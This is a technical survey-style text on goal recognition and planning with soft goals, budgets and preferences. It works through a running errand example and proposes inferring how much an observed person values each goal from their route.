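Masters and Sardina prove that when the task is to infer where someone is going on a map, most of the person's route has no effect on the ranking of possible destinations.

The first simplification replaces c(G, ¬O) with c(G), which a route planner can compute more easily. This changes the cost difference only if every optimal path to the goal passes through the observed locations.

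They then split the cheapest path through the observed locations into three parts: from the start to the first observed location, from there to the last one, and from the last one to the goal. The first two parts are the same for every candidate, so they cannot affect the order. For a start s and a present position n, we can rank the goals by

d(n, G) − d(s, G),

where d is the cheapest cost of travelling between two places, and the lowest result is the most probable goal.

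Suppose Ana is now 3 minutes from the pharmacy and 11 minutes from the bakery. The pharmacy scores 3 − 10 = −7 and the bakery 11 − 15 = −4, so the pharmacy ranks higher. The ranking would be the same whether she had taken 8 minutes or 40 to reach this point.

The formula was tested on 774 problems built from game maps and room layouts. It always ranked the same goal first, or tied for first, as the 2010 formula did, although the probabilities usually differed. On the room layouts it took about three seconds per problem, while the 2010 formula took from one minute to more than the three-minute time limit.

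The two formulas can disagree when the observed route is optimal for several goals and is the only optimal route to at least one of them. This is common on railways. Suppose a passenger boards a Circle Line train in London at Edgware Road, and an observer sees them at Great Portland Street. King's Cross, Moorgate and Liverpool Street all lie further along the line. The simpler formula ranks them equally. The 2010 formula ranks King's Cross first and Moorgate second, because the alternative is to travel the other way around the line, and that detour is longest for King's Cross. Masters and Sardina doubt that this is a valid reason to favour King's Cross. The ranking comes from the shape of the line and would be the same for every passenger.

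They also derive a radius around each goal within which that goal is certain to be the most probable, assuming equal priors. To find the radius for one of two goals, they add the distance between the goals to the distance from the start to that goal, subtract the distance from the start to the other goal, and halve the result. For Ana's pharmacy it is (12 + 10 − 15)/2 = 3.5 minutes, and for the bakery it is (12 + 15 − 10)/2 = 8.5 minutes. These radii depend only on the three walking times, so they would be the same for someone who urgently needed medicine and someone who was out of shampoo.

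Some of the discarded information could help identify the goal. A person who walks straight to an airport gate is arguably more likely to be heading there than one who has zigzagged between several gates, but neither formula can distinguish the two. Outside route planning, the present position is sometimes not enough to identify the goal. Masters and Sardina imagine someone who loads a gun and then arrives at an airport, where the candidate goals are shooting the ambassador and going on holiday. An observer can tell which goal is more likely only by considering the loaded gun as well as the arrival.

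A cost-based recogniser also discards information about what the person likes. In another of their examples, a traveller leaves Melbourne for either Sydney or Adelaide and turns up at Lakes Entrance, on the coast to the east. The recogniser correctly identifies Sydney as the destination, but predicts that the traveller will continue along the lowest-cost route, through inland towns such as Bombala. Someone who has chosen the scenic coast road so far will more likely go on to Eden. They suggest that a recogniser could use the whole route to build a cost function that favours coastal places. In 2019 they knew of no plan recognition system that did this.

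### Recognisers from 2025 and 2026

Recent recognisers differ in the evidence they use and how they compute, but all except a few with richer hypotheses still choose among candidate goals. Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025), in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, assess each goal hypothesis with policies (learned rules for acting) instead of a planner. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the list of candidates change over time, and its recogniser outputs one goal from the current list at each step.

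*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) uses domains in which large tasks break down into smaller ones. For example, making soup involves chopping an onion and cooking it. In the kitchen domain, the candidate goals are more than 1,000 menus made from 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts. Every menu has the same prior. The likelihood compares the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan overall, so any fixed value for a menu would cancel here too.

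Given the first 20% of the actions, the method ranked the correct menu first in 10.5% of problems, compared with 6.0% for an earlier recogniser. Given 80% of the actions, it ranked the correct menu first in 80.3% of problems, below the earlier recogniser's 91.5%, though it placed the correct menu in its top three in 96.3%. The complete correct answer would be "main dish and dessert" even if the cook cared about the main dish and made the dessert only out of politeness.

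Gusmão and colleagues gave language models the same task. Each model had to score every candidate goal, with the scores adding up to 1, and the researchers judged the answers by the test behind Q in the 2010 paper. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, was correct in 47% of problems with a tenth of the actions and 79% with all of them. The older GPT-4o was correct in 44% with a tenth of the actions, 45% with all of them, and only 32% to 38% in between. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o relied on general knowledge about which goals are likely and made little use of the actions. In effect, its scores reflected a prior about typical goals in such domains, not about the preferences of the observed agent.

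*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* introduces a dataset that tests whether a recogniser can identify the same goal from different plans for reaching it. Earlier benchmarks tended to contain the kinds of plan that one type of planner produces. The new dataset has five plans for each goal, and a goal counts as recognised only if the recogniser succeeds on a required share of them.

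In tests of the landmark method with a tenth of the actions, the measured share of returned goals that were correct fell from 81% when the recogniser did not have to succeed on a set share of the five plans to 13% when it had to succeed on all five. With all the actions, it fell only from 95% to 93%. A person might prefer one of the five plans, for example because it avoids violating a soft constraint, but a perfect score requires the recogniser to give the same answer for all of them.

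In the studies above, the observer has no control over the evidence. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) lets the observer move around a grid to get a better view of the agent. The observer sees a square of five by five cells in front of it and keeps a probability for each of the three places the agent could be heading for. It updates these probabilities even when the agent is out of sight, because an empty view is evidence that the agent went elsewhere. A run counts as a success if the true goal has a probability above 0.5 at the end.

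When the agent started close by on the larger grid, their tree-search method succeeded in 86% of runs, compared with 28% for an observer that moved at random and used a passive recogniser. When the agent started further away, tree search succeeded in 30% of runs and the random observer in 12%, while a simpler strategy that always moved toward the agent's most likely position succeeded in 60%.

The simulated agents in this study had preferences about their routes. Each had a private map of penalties for crossing cells and took the path with the lowest total penalty, so its route could look inefficient to an observer without the map. For instance, an agent might walk around a high-penalty cell on the direct path. The observer's model allowed for such deviations by assuming that the agent sometimes acts at random. The model did not try to recover the map, and its success rate depended only on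 the probability it gave to the right destination.

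## How planners represent soft goals, trade-offs and limited budgets

If Ana has three errands but time for only two, a classical planner given all three as its goal finds no plan, and someone has to decide which errand to drop. Researchers have developed several ways to give a planner the information to make that decision. An observer would need the same information about Ana to predict or explain her choice.

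### Budgets and net benefit

Smith (2004), in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, described the problem with examples from NASA. Telescopes such as Hubble receive far more requests than they can carry out, and a Mars rover can reach only a few of the rocks that geologists would like to study. Planners at the time were given one fixed set of goals and failed if they could not achieve all of it. In practice, people often went down the list of requests in order of importance and accepted each one that still fitted. This can work well if a goal uses the same resources whatever else is in the plan, but it doesn't work well for a rover because the resources needed to reach a rock depend on where the rover was before.

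In one of Smith's examples, a rover has 8 units of energy. From its present position, it would need 7 units to sample one rock, 5 to photograph that rock, and 5 to photograph another. Although the separate requirements for any two of these experiments add up to more than 8, the sample and the photograph at the first rock need only 8 together, because they share a drive that uses 4. The two photographs also need 8 together, because the rocks are close to each other. The rover can therefore complete either pair, and the better choice depends on whether the sample is worth more than the photograph of the second rock.

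This is oversubscription planning. Domshlak and Mirkis (2015), in *Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search*, define it with a function u that gives each end state a value, a cost for each action, and a budget b. The quality of a plan π is

Q(π) = u(end state of π) if c(π) ≤ b, and −∞ otherwise.

Value and cost never appear in the same sum, so they need no common unit. In net-benefit planning they share a scale, and the planner subtracts the cost from the value. Van den Briel and colleagues (2004), in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*, developed three early techniques for this version. As their title suggests, the names overlap, and Domshlak and Mirkis complain that authors often call quite different problems "oversubscription planning". They sort the main ones by whether value and cost are requirements or matters of degree:

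| | The goals are a requirement | More value is better |
|---|---|---|
| **Less cost is better** | Classical planning | Net-benefit planning |
| **The budget is a requirement** | Cost-bounded planning | Oversubscription planning |

The two models on the right can produce different plans for Ana. Suppose again that the pharmacy errand is worth 30 minutes to her and the bakery errand 10. Going only to the pharmacy takes 10 minutes, for a net benefit of 30 − 10 = 20. Doing both errands takes 22 minutes, for a net benefit of 40 − 22 = 18. A net-benefit planner therefore skips the bakery, because it adds 12 minutes for an errand worth 10. An oversubscription planner with a budget of 25 minutes includes both errands, because they fit and have the highest total value. With a budget of 20 minutes, it includes only the pharmacy.

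Net-benefit planning assumes that Ana would trade errands for minutes at a fixed rate, so the fortieth minute matters as much as the first. Oversubscription planning assumes that she doesn't mind how many minutes she uses up to the limit, and that no errand could justify exceeding it. This second set of assumptions fits a rover's battery or a parking meter well, but not someone with a free afternoon.

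The values assigned to goals also have different meanings in the two kinds of planning. If we multiply the values of both errands by ten, the oversubscription plan stays the same for any budget, while the net-benefit plan changes from the pharmacy alone to both shops. An oversubscription planner uses the values only to compare sets of goals. If Ana has two errands and time for only one, the plan depends on which she prefers. If she has three, and could do either the first or the other two, it depends on whether the first is worth more to her than the other two combined.

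A budget makes goals compete even when they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose that each goal takes one action and no action affects any other goal. A net-benefit planner can then consider each goal separately and achieve those worth more than they cost. An oversubscription planner has to find the most valuable combination that fits the budget, which is the knapsack problem. *In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Katz and Mirkis, 2016) uses this connection to prove that oversubscription planning is NP-complete even in this simple case, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. An observer can also infer different things from a skipped goal under the two models. If Ana follows the net-benefit model and her errands are independent, an errand she skips is worth no more to her than it costs. If she has a budget, she may value the errand highly but have spent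 the time on something else.

Some planners assign no values to soft goals. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) defines a problem with hard goals, soft goals and a budget but no utility function, because it assumes that users' preferences over the soft goals are hard to elicit and do not fit into such a function. The user makes the trade-off, using explanations of how the goals conflict.

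### Penalties in PDDL3

Take the cook from earlier, who would like a clean kitchen at the end and would rather not turn on the oven. In PDDL3, these two preferences and the formula for scoring plans could look like this:

```
(preference clean (at end (kitchen-clean)))
(preference cool (always (not (oven-on))))

(:metric minimize (+ (minutes-used)
                     (* 15 (is-violated clean))
                     (* 10 (is-violated cool))))
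```

The term "is-violated" counts how many preferences with that name the plan breaks, which here is 0 or 1. A dirty kitchen is therefore as bad as 15 minutes of work, and using the oven is as bad as 10 minutes. Suppose a baked dish takes 30 minutes, a dish on the stove takes 35, and washing up takes 12. Using the stove and washing up scores 47, the lowest total, while baking and washing up scores 52. If the dish on the stove took 45 minutes, its total would rise to 57, and baking and washing up would have the lowest total.

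Gerevini and Long also provide operators for conditions that should hold at some point, at most once, before a deadline, or before some other condition. A preference is either satisfied or not, so with the formula above, a minute of oven use carries the same penalty as an hour.

The way a user groups conditions can matter as much as the weights. For example, if "every tourist visits Paris" is a single preference, the plan incurs one penalty however many tourists miss the city, whereas a separate preference for each tourist adds a penalty for each one who misses it. When one tourist cannot go, taking the others reduces the total penalty only if the preferences are separate.

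Gerevini and Long considered a qualitative approach before choosing numerical penalties, which let them compare two plans when each satisfies a preference that the other breaks. Wellman and Doyle's analysis leaves such cases undecided.

### Rankings without numbers

A user who cannot supply penalties may still be able to rank alternatives. Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011) developed LPP, a language for expressing such rankings, in *Specifying and computing preferred plans*. Their example is Claire, who is tired and hungry and wants to end the evening at home and fed. She can cook, order take-out or go to a restaurant.

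The basic statement in LPP is a list of alternatives from best to worst. Claire's list for food is spaghetti, then pizza, then crêpes. A plan is ranked by the best alternative it satisfies, so eating both pizza and crêpes is as good as eating only pizza. A plan that satisfies none of the alternatives ranks last. An alternative can describe the whole course of a plan, such as "never drives while it is snowing". A statement can also have a condition. For example, if Claire already has the ingredients for something she knows how to make, she prefers to stay in and cook.

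The levels can be words, such as "best", "good", "indifferent", "bad" and "worst", or numbers between 0 and 1 that show how far an alternative is from the ideal. Claire gives spaghetti 0, pizza 0.4 and crêpes 0.5, so she likes pizza only a little more than crêpes. A second list ranks the ways of getting food: take-out (0), cooking without leaving home (0.2), a restaurant (0.7), and cooking after going out (0.9).

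When the lists conflict, a user can combine them without numbers by putting one list first and using the other only to break ties. This is a lexicographic order. Claire's numbers show what it leaves out. Consider two choices she might face:

- She can order crêpes or go to a restaurant for pizza. If food comes first, she goes out, although she hardly cares about the difference between the two dishes and strongly prefers take-out.
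- She can order crêpes or cook spaghetti with what she has at home. If convenience comes first, she orders the crêpes, although she much prefers spaghetti and barely minds cooking.

Adding the levels gives crêpes in the first case (0.5 against 1.1) and spaghetti in the second (0.2 against 0.5). Neither lexicographic order gives both answers. LPP allows addition, but only if the levels can be added, which requires Claire to say how much worse one option is than another.

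### Turning soft goals into ordinary goals

A planner that balances the value of goals against the cost of reaching them seems to need new algorithms, since it has to choose a set of goals as well as a plan. Keyder and Geffner proved that it doesn't. They rewrite the problem so that each soft goal p gives rise to a new hard goal p′, which we can read as "the question of p is settled". The planner can achieve p′ in two ways:

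- The action collect(p) costs nothing and requires that p is true.
- The action forgo(p) costs u(p) and requires that p is false.

The new problem also has an action called "end". A plan can use only the original actions before "end", and only collect and forgo actions after it. Collect and forgo actions each use up a fact that no action restores, so each soft goal is collected or forgone exactly once. Every plan π′ for the new problem is therefore a plan π for the original problem, followed by "end" and one collect or forgo action for each soft goal.

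The cost of the longer plan is the cost of π plus the value of every soft goal that π misses. The value of the missed goals equals the value of all soft goals minus the value of those achieved, so

c(π′) = c(π) + Σ u(p) over missed goals = Σ u(p) over all soft goals − u(π),

where u(π) is the net benefit of π. The sum over all soft goals is the same for every plan. A plan with a higher net benefit therefore always has a lower cost in the new problem, and the best plans are the same in both. For Ana, the sum is 30 + 10 = 40:

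| Trip | Net benefit | Travel cost | Cost of forgone errands | Cost in the new problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Home to P | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Home to B | −5 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Home to P to B | 18 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Home to B to P | 13 | 27 | 0 | 27 |

In the standard recognition formula, the value of a goal cancels because every plan compared reaches that goal. Every plan in the rewritten problem also reaches all its hard goals, but a plan that skips an errand includes the cost of forgoing it. Ana's values therefore remain in the comparison as action costs.

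The method also works for combinations of facts and for things to avoid. Ana had to take her medicine with bread, so we can assign a value of 30 to visiting both the pharmacy and the bakery, and no value to visiting only one. The net benefit is then 8 for both shops, 0 for staying at home, −10 for the pharmacy alone and −15 for the bakery alone. This preference order made it unsafe to split her goal into two. The method handles a penalty for a condition by replacing it with an equal reward for avoiding that condition.

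Keyder and Geffner tested the rewriting on the 180 problems in the optimal net-benefit track of the 2008 International Planning Competition. The three planners built for that track had solved 71, 55 and 49 of them. With the same limits on time and memory, two ordinary planners from the HSP family solved 78 and 71 of the rewritten problems, and a third, Mips-XXL, solved 50. Gamer's net-benefit version had won the track, but its ordinary version could run on only half of the problems. It solved 47 of that half after rewriting, compared with 42 for the net-benefit version on the originals.

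The specialised HSP planner solved only 49 problems, partly because it computed an optimal plan for roughly every subset of the soft goals, and the number of subsets doubles with each added goal. In a separate test of planners that look for good plans without guaranteeing the best, an ordinary planner called LAMA found the best plan, or tied for it, in 97 of 110 problems. The best of three specialised planners did so in 34.

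### Rewriting problems with a budget

Oversubscription problems need a small change, because a planner cannot add the value of missed goals to minutes if the two have no common unit. Katz, Keyder and colleagues (2019), in *Oversubscription Planning as Classical Planning with Multiple Cost Functions*, use two separate cost functions. The planner minimises the first, which measures the value of the goals it misses, and keeps the second, which measures the original costs, within the budget. If Ana has 20 minutes, visiting both shops misses no goals but takes 22 minutes, so the planner rules it out. Visiting only the pharmacy misses a value of 10 and visiting only the bakery misses 30, so the planner chooses the pharmacy.

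These methods assume that the planner can build any plan that fits the budget. In *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026) study the case in which the budget shrinks after a plan has been made and the planner may only delete actions. The remaining actions must stay in their original order and still be possible to carry out. Finding the most valuable reduced plan is also hard, since deciding whether some reduction reaches a given value is NP-complete. They solve the problem exactly in two ways, one of which turns it into an oversubscription problem.

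This restriction can change which goal the agent achieves. Suppose Ana now values the bakery errand more, and she has planned to walk to the pharmacy and then to the bakery. She then learns that she has only 15 minutes. If she planned again from scratch, she would walk straight to the bakery, which takes exactly 15 minutes. If she can only shorten her old plan, she does the pharmacy errand, because the only walk to the bakery in that plan starts at the pharmacy. An observer who did not know about the old plan would conclude that she values the pharmacy errand more.

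### Constraints on the course of the plan

A planner can check a soft goal by looking at the final state, but that state may not show whether the plan broke a soft constraint along the way. The cook's oven may be off at the end of the evening whether or not anyone used it, so the planner has to keep a record. *Planning with Always Preferences by Compilation into STRIPS with Action Costs* (Ceriani and Gerevini, 2015) presents a way to do this for conditions that should hold throughout a plan, such as keeping all room doors closed whenever a surveillance robot is outside a room.

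Wright, Mattmüller and Nebel extended the approach to a much larger class of constraints in *Compiling Away Soft Trajectory Constraints in Planning* (2018). They translate each constraint into a finite automaton, a small machine that changes state as the plan proceeds. The automaton for the oven needs two states, "never on so far" and "has been on". A new variable in the planning problem stores the current state, and every action updates it. A last action, "penalize", adds the penalty for each automaton that ends in a violating state. Wright and colleagues show that this action can be broken down into Keyder and Geffner's end, collect and forgo actions, so soft goals are a special case.

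Researchers also tried adding penalties during the plan, to guide the search earlier. In one version, an action that breaks a constraint adds a penalty, and an action that restores the constraint subtracts it. This preserves the best plans, but many planning methods cannot handle the negative costs. Two other versions avoid negative costs by adding a penalty at each step where a constraint remains unsatisfied, but they can change which plan is best. If there are no hard goals, doing nothing can have a lower total cost than a plan that satisfies the constraints after several steps. A penalty of 10 for using the oven at all expresses a different preference from a penalty of 10 for each minute of use.

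In another experiment, Wright and colleagues set the penalties to zero and counted how many soft constraints the plans satisfied anyway. Three of their test domains had constraints on the course of the plan. Among the problems that the planner solved, the average shares were:

| Domain | Satisfied with penalties | Satisfied without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 47% | 20% |
| Storage | 99.9% | 48% |
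| Trucks | 100% | 100% |

An observer who saw only the truck plans could not tell whether the agent cared about the constraints. In the storage domain, plans made without regard for the constraints still satisfied almost half of them. A plan that satisfies a constraint is therefore weak evidence that the person prefers to satisfy it, unless they would have gained something by violating it.

The people who built the tests set the penalties. In another domain, pathways, Wright and colleagues made the penalties ten times larger, because otherwise the best plan would have been to do nothing and ignore every preference.

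In *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, Percassi and Gerevini (2019) work out in advance whether each action can break each constraint, threaten it in some states, help to satisfy it, or have no effect on it. Actions that affect a constraint then switch its "violated" marker on or off as needed. At the end, the planner can collect the constraint if the marker is off and must otherwise forgo it.

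They compared seven ordinary planners on rewritten problems with LPRPG-P, a planner that handles preferences directly. On each of 100 problems, a planner could earn up to one point, depending on how close its plan came to the best one known. Five of the seven scored higher than LPRPG-P's 69.8, and the best scored 78.5. But in TPP, a domain with many soft goals, LPRPG-P scored 18.7 out of 20 and no ordinary planner reached 10. Keyder and Geffner's proof guarantees that rewriting a problem keeps the best plans the same, but a planner may still not find them quickly.

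### What an observer would have to infer

In all of these models, a user or researcher supplies the preferences and the planner supplies the behaviour. Running a model backwards would mean recovering the preferences from the behaviour, and what there is to recover depends on the model:

| Model | What the observer would have to infer | Example for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | A set of facts | The pharmacy errand is done |
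| Ranked preference language | A ranking of alternatives, and priorities among rankings | The pharmacy ranks above the bakery, and errands come before saving time |
| Net-benefit planning | A weight for each soft goal, in units of cost | The pharmacy is worth 30 minutes and the bakery 10 |
| Oversubscription planning | Relative weights and a budget | The pharmacy is worth three times as much as the bakery, and she has 20 minutes |
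| PDDL3 preferences | A penalty for each soft goal and soft constraint, in units of cost | Missing the pharmacy is as bad as 30 minutes of walking, and crossing the busy road is as bad as 3 |

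## Recognising weighted goals instead of a single end state

Bayes' rule can compare any hypotheses that assign a probability to the observed actions, so a recogniser could rank pairs of weights, such as "the pharmacy is worth 30 minutes to Ana and the bakery 10", instead of end states such as "both errands done". It would then be estimating the strength of Ana's preferences directly, to the extent that her actions reveal it.

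### What one trip shows about two weights

Suppose an observer sees Ana's whole trip, from home to the pharmacy and on to the bakery, which takes 22 minutes. Suppose also that she chooses as a net-benefit planner would, so no other trip would have been worth more to her. Her trip has a net benefit of u_P + u_B − 22, and we can compare it with each alternative:

| Alternative | Net benefit | What her choice implies |
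|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy only | u_P − 10 | u_B is at least 12 |
| Bakery only | u_B − 15 | u_P is at least 7 |
| Stay at home | 0 | u_P + u_B is at least 22 |
| Bakery, then pharmacy | u_P + u_B − 27 | Nothing, since this trip is always worse |

The first two bounds are the minutes each errand adds to a trip for the other. The third does not follow from them, because if the pharmacy were worth 8 minutes and the bakery 12, each errand would be worth adding to a trip for the other, but the two together would not justify leaving home.

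Many pairs of weights satisfy all three conditions. Two of them are (8, 100) and (100, 14), with the pharmacy's value first. If Ana has time for only one errand, she should go to the bakery under the first pair and to the pharmacy under the second. In either case, going only to the other shop would leave her worse off than staying at home. An observer who has correctly recognised that her goal is "both errands" cannot tell which of the two pairs she has.

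The observer learns even less from the trip if Ana has a fixed time budget and doesn't weigh minutes against errands. With at least 22 minutes available, she would do both errands whatever positive values they had for her, so the observer learns that her budget is at least 22 minutes but nothing about the weights.

### Giving a recogniser weighted candidates

We can put the net-benefit version into the standard recognition method by combining two results from earlier sections. Keyder and Geffner turn soft goals into ordinary ones by penalising a plan for each goal it forgoes, and Ramírez and Geffner compare optimal plans with and without the observed actions. We derived the combination below ourselves; it appears in neither paper.

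Each candidate is now a pair (u_P, u_B). In the rewritten problem, forgoing the pharmacy errand adds a penalty of u_P, and forgoing the bakery errand adds u_B. The observed sequence O has two legs, "home to P" and "P to B".

1. The cheapest plan that contains both legs costs 22, because Ana forgoes nothing.
2. A plan without the full sequence can take four forms. Ana can do both errands in the other order for 27, do only the pharmacy errand for 10 + u_B, do only the bakery errand for 15 + u_P, or stay at home for u_P + u_B.
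3. The cost difference is 22 minus the smallest of those four numbers:

Δ = 22 − min(27, 10 + u_B, 15 + u_P, u_P + u_B).

The formula from 2010 then converts Δ into a likelihood, 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)):

| Weights (u_P, u_B) | Cheapest plan without the sequence | Cost difference | Likelihood, β = 0.1 | Likelihood, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | Stay at home, 10 | 12 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| (30, 10) | Pharmacy only, 20 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
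| (8, 100) | Bakery only, 23 | −1 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| (100, 14) | Pharmacy only, 24 | −2 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| (100, 100) | Bakery, then pharmacy, 27 | −5 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

The weights no longer cancel, because some of the plans in the comparison skip an errand and pay for it.

This also changes the result for Ana's walk to the pharmacy. With the pharmacy errand as a hard goal, the likelihood was 0.85 at β = 0.1 whatever the medicine was worth. Suppose instead that the errand is a soft goal and the bakery is worth nothing to her. If the medicine is worth 12 minutes to her, her best alternative to the walk is to forgo it, so the cost difference is 10 − 12 = −2 and the likelihood is 0.55. If it is worth 300 minutes, her best alternative is to reach the pharmacy by way of the bakery, so the difference is 10 − 27 = −17 and the likelihood is 0.85 again.

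### Why large weights look alike

In the two-errand case, raising the weights raises the smallest of the four numbers only until it reaches 27, the time Ana would need to do both errands in the other order. It reaches 27 once u_P is at least 12 and u_B is at least 17, so the pair (12, 17) has exactly the same likelihood as (100, 100) or (1,000, 1,000). With weights at least this high, the weighted candidate gives the same answer as the hard goal "both errands", because both have a cost difference of 22 − 27 = −5.

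Removing the alternative route would help only a little. If Ana could not get from the bakery to the pharmacy, the 27 would drop out of the formula, and the cost difference for (100, 100) would be 22 − 110 = −88, giving a likelihood of almost 1. Pairs that satisfy all three inequalities have a cost difference of zero or less, so their likelihoods are between 0.5 and 1 for any β. A single trip can therefore change the odds between two such pairs by at most a factor of two.

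The inequalities mark the points where the likelihood passes 0.5, so they act as soft lower bounds. A pair that breaks one, such as (30, 10), becomes less probable but remains possible, because the method allows for imperfect choices. There is no upper bound. To infer one, the observer needs to see Ana decline to make an effort, such as by skipping the bakery because it was too far.

Without an upper bound, any estimate of the weights depends heavily on the prior. Suppose an observer considers all values from 0 to 60 minutes equally likely for each errand. After the trip, with β = 0.1, the average estimate for the pharmacy is about 31 minutes. If the range is instead 0 to 600 minutes, the same trip gives an average of about 301 minutes.

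The calculation also assumes that doing both errands is worth the sum of their separate values. Suppose Ana needs bread to take her medicine, so that doing both errands is worth 30 minutes and doing only one is worth nothing. The lowest-cost plan without the observed sequence is again the 27-minute trip, so the cost difference is −5, the same as for (100, 100). We therefore cannot tell from the trip whether she values each errand separately or only the combination.

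Computation is a smaller obstacle. If each of five errands can have ten different weights, there are 100,000 candidate sets of weights, and calling the planner twice for each would take a long time. But the travel costs don't depend on the weights, so the planner only has to find the lowest-cost trip for each of the 32 possible sets of errands, with and without the observed actions. Simple addition then gives the cost difference for every candidate.

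### Candidates that describe the course of a plan

Some published recognisers use hypotheses richer than a set of facts that hold at the end. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues, 2023) lets each candidate be a formula about the order of events. For example, one candidate is that a household robot wipes a desk and later puts a book on it, and another is that it does these in the reverse order. A formula can also require one condition to hold until another becomes true, such as nobody being in the kitchen until the robot has cleaned it.

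Actions in these domains can have several outcomes. For example, a car driving to the next town may get a flat tyre. The planner therefore produces a policy for each formula, which specifies an action for every situation that may arise. The recogniser lists the ways each policy could unfold and calculates the average number of steps remaining after each observed action. A formula gets a higher probability if the observed actions bring the agent closer to satisfying it than to satisfying its rivals. It gets a lower probability if two successive observations never occur in that order under its policy.

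The recogniser was also tested on formulas that require one thing before another, with four candidates on average. It identified the right formula in 68% of problems when given a tenth of the actions (about two), and in 94% when given all of them. It can distinguish goals that end in the same state but differ in how the agent gets there.

The recogniser infers which formula the agent is pursuing. The researchers supply the possible formulas, the domain model and the prior, and every action costs 1. They also assume that the recogniser "knows the preference relation over actions" of the observed agent, so preferences over actions are an input.

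A plan still either satisfies a formula or doesn't. Suppose Ana goes to the bakery first because the bread sells out early, and takes 27 minutes instead of 22. A recogniser with suitable candidate goals could identify "the bakery before the pharmacy" as her goal. It would give the same answer whether she would accept an extra hour to keep that order or only the five minutes she spent. If we treat the order as a soft constraint, her trip shows that breaking it is at least as bad for her as five more minutes of walking, which is another lower bound.

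### Candidates that describe tasks

The hypotheses in the kitchen study by Zhang and colleagues are networks of tasks. In their model, the cook chooses a method for each task, with less demanding methods more probable, and then carries out the resulting actions in some feasible order. The observer sees some or all of these actions.

The recogniser infers the tasks at the top of the network, such as making a particular main dish and dessert. The researchers supply the possible methods, a cost for each method and a prior for each menu. The costs could represent a cook's preferences, for instance a dislike of frying, but in the kitchen experiment every method had the same cost.

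Task networks can also lead a recogniser to infer goals that the person does not have. Zhang and colleagues took a record of someone making spaghetti carbonara and inserted an unrelated step in which the cook adds milk. An earlier recogniser, which has to assign every observed action to some task, then inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. A soft goal missing from the task network could cause the same error. For example, a cook who likes a clean kitchen might wipe the counter halfway through, which is not a step in any dish the recogniser knows.

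Their probabilistic model can treat such an action as unrelated to the menu, which lowers the menu's probability without ruling it out. Applying this fully requires a planner that can insert extra actions into a task network, but they had no such planner. The model also cannot distinguish an extra action that served a preference from one that was a mistake.

### Recognisers that take preferences as inputs

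Other methods use the observed agent's preferences to identify the goal. In *A preference-based interpretation of other agents' actions*, Lang (2004) starts from a preference relation over plans and infers which goals would make the observed actions reasonable. The relation could be that the agent prefers shorter plans or, more weakly, only that it avoids plans with superfluous actions.

The choice of relation changes the inferred goals. Ana walks from home to the pharmacy, which is a detour if she is going to the bakery. If she always prefers the quickest plan, the bakery errand alone cannot be her goal. If she merely avoids superfluous actions, it can be, because walking to the pharmacy and then to the bakery is a plan that fails if either leg is removed. Lang points out that an observer might use the weaker relation because the agent does not care about length, because the agent cares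 but sometimes misses the shortest plan, or because the observer does not know the agent's costs.

Lang treats goals as all-or-nothing "for the sake of simplicity" and mentions a utility function over states as a more general model. The observer would then have to infer the utility function, which is the problem of inferring the weights u_P and u_B.

Mao and Gratch's 2004 method also takes the observed agent's values as an input, and uses them to choose between equally probable goals. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka note in *Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)* (2007) that the method assumes the agent is rational. To choose between Ana's two errands, it would need u_P and u_B in advance, and would output her intention.

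### When the utility belongs to the observer

In Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's "utility-based plan recognition", the utilities measure how much each hypothesis matters to the observer, not what the observed person values. The observer may need to act on an unlikely hypothesis if ignoring it would be harmful. For example, a sequence of computer commands may have a common harmless explanation and a rare one in which the user is trying to take down the system. An administrator has good reason to investigate the rare one.

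They work through an airport example in *Utility-Based Plan Recognition*. A security system sees a passenger stop and bend down, but cannot see whether the passenger is holding a suitcase. The passenger may be putting a suitcase down or picking one up:

| Hypothesis | Unscaled probability | Scaled probability | Cost to the observer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a suitcase down | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
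| Picking a suitcase up | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The most probable hypothesis is "picking up", but ranking by expected cost puts "putting down" first because an abandoned suitcase may be dangerous. The cost of 10 reflects the danger to the airport, so it would be the same even if the passenger had forgotten the suitcase and would be very upset to lose it.

Suppose a pharmacist about to close sees Ana in the street and thinks there is a 30% chance that she is coming to the shop. The pharmacist may decide to wait because losing a sale is worse than closing two minutes late. That decision is based on the pharmacist's losses and does not show how much Ana wants the medicine. If the observer is an assistant working for Ana, however, the relevant losses are hers, and calculating them requires u_P and u_B.

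### Systems that learn part of the answer

We found no system that infers soft-goal weights in oversubscription planning from observed plans, though our search was not exhaustive. Recent work still uses end states as the candidate goals. For example, *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) models an observer who assigns probabilities to possible goal states.

The closest method we found learns action costs. In *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans*, Morales, Pozanco and colleagues (2024) take a set of complete plans, each with a known goal, and look for costs that make as many of the plans as possible optimal. One application is a navigation tool that learns from drivers' routes which roads they prefer.

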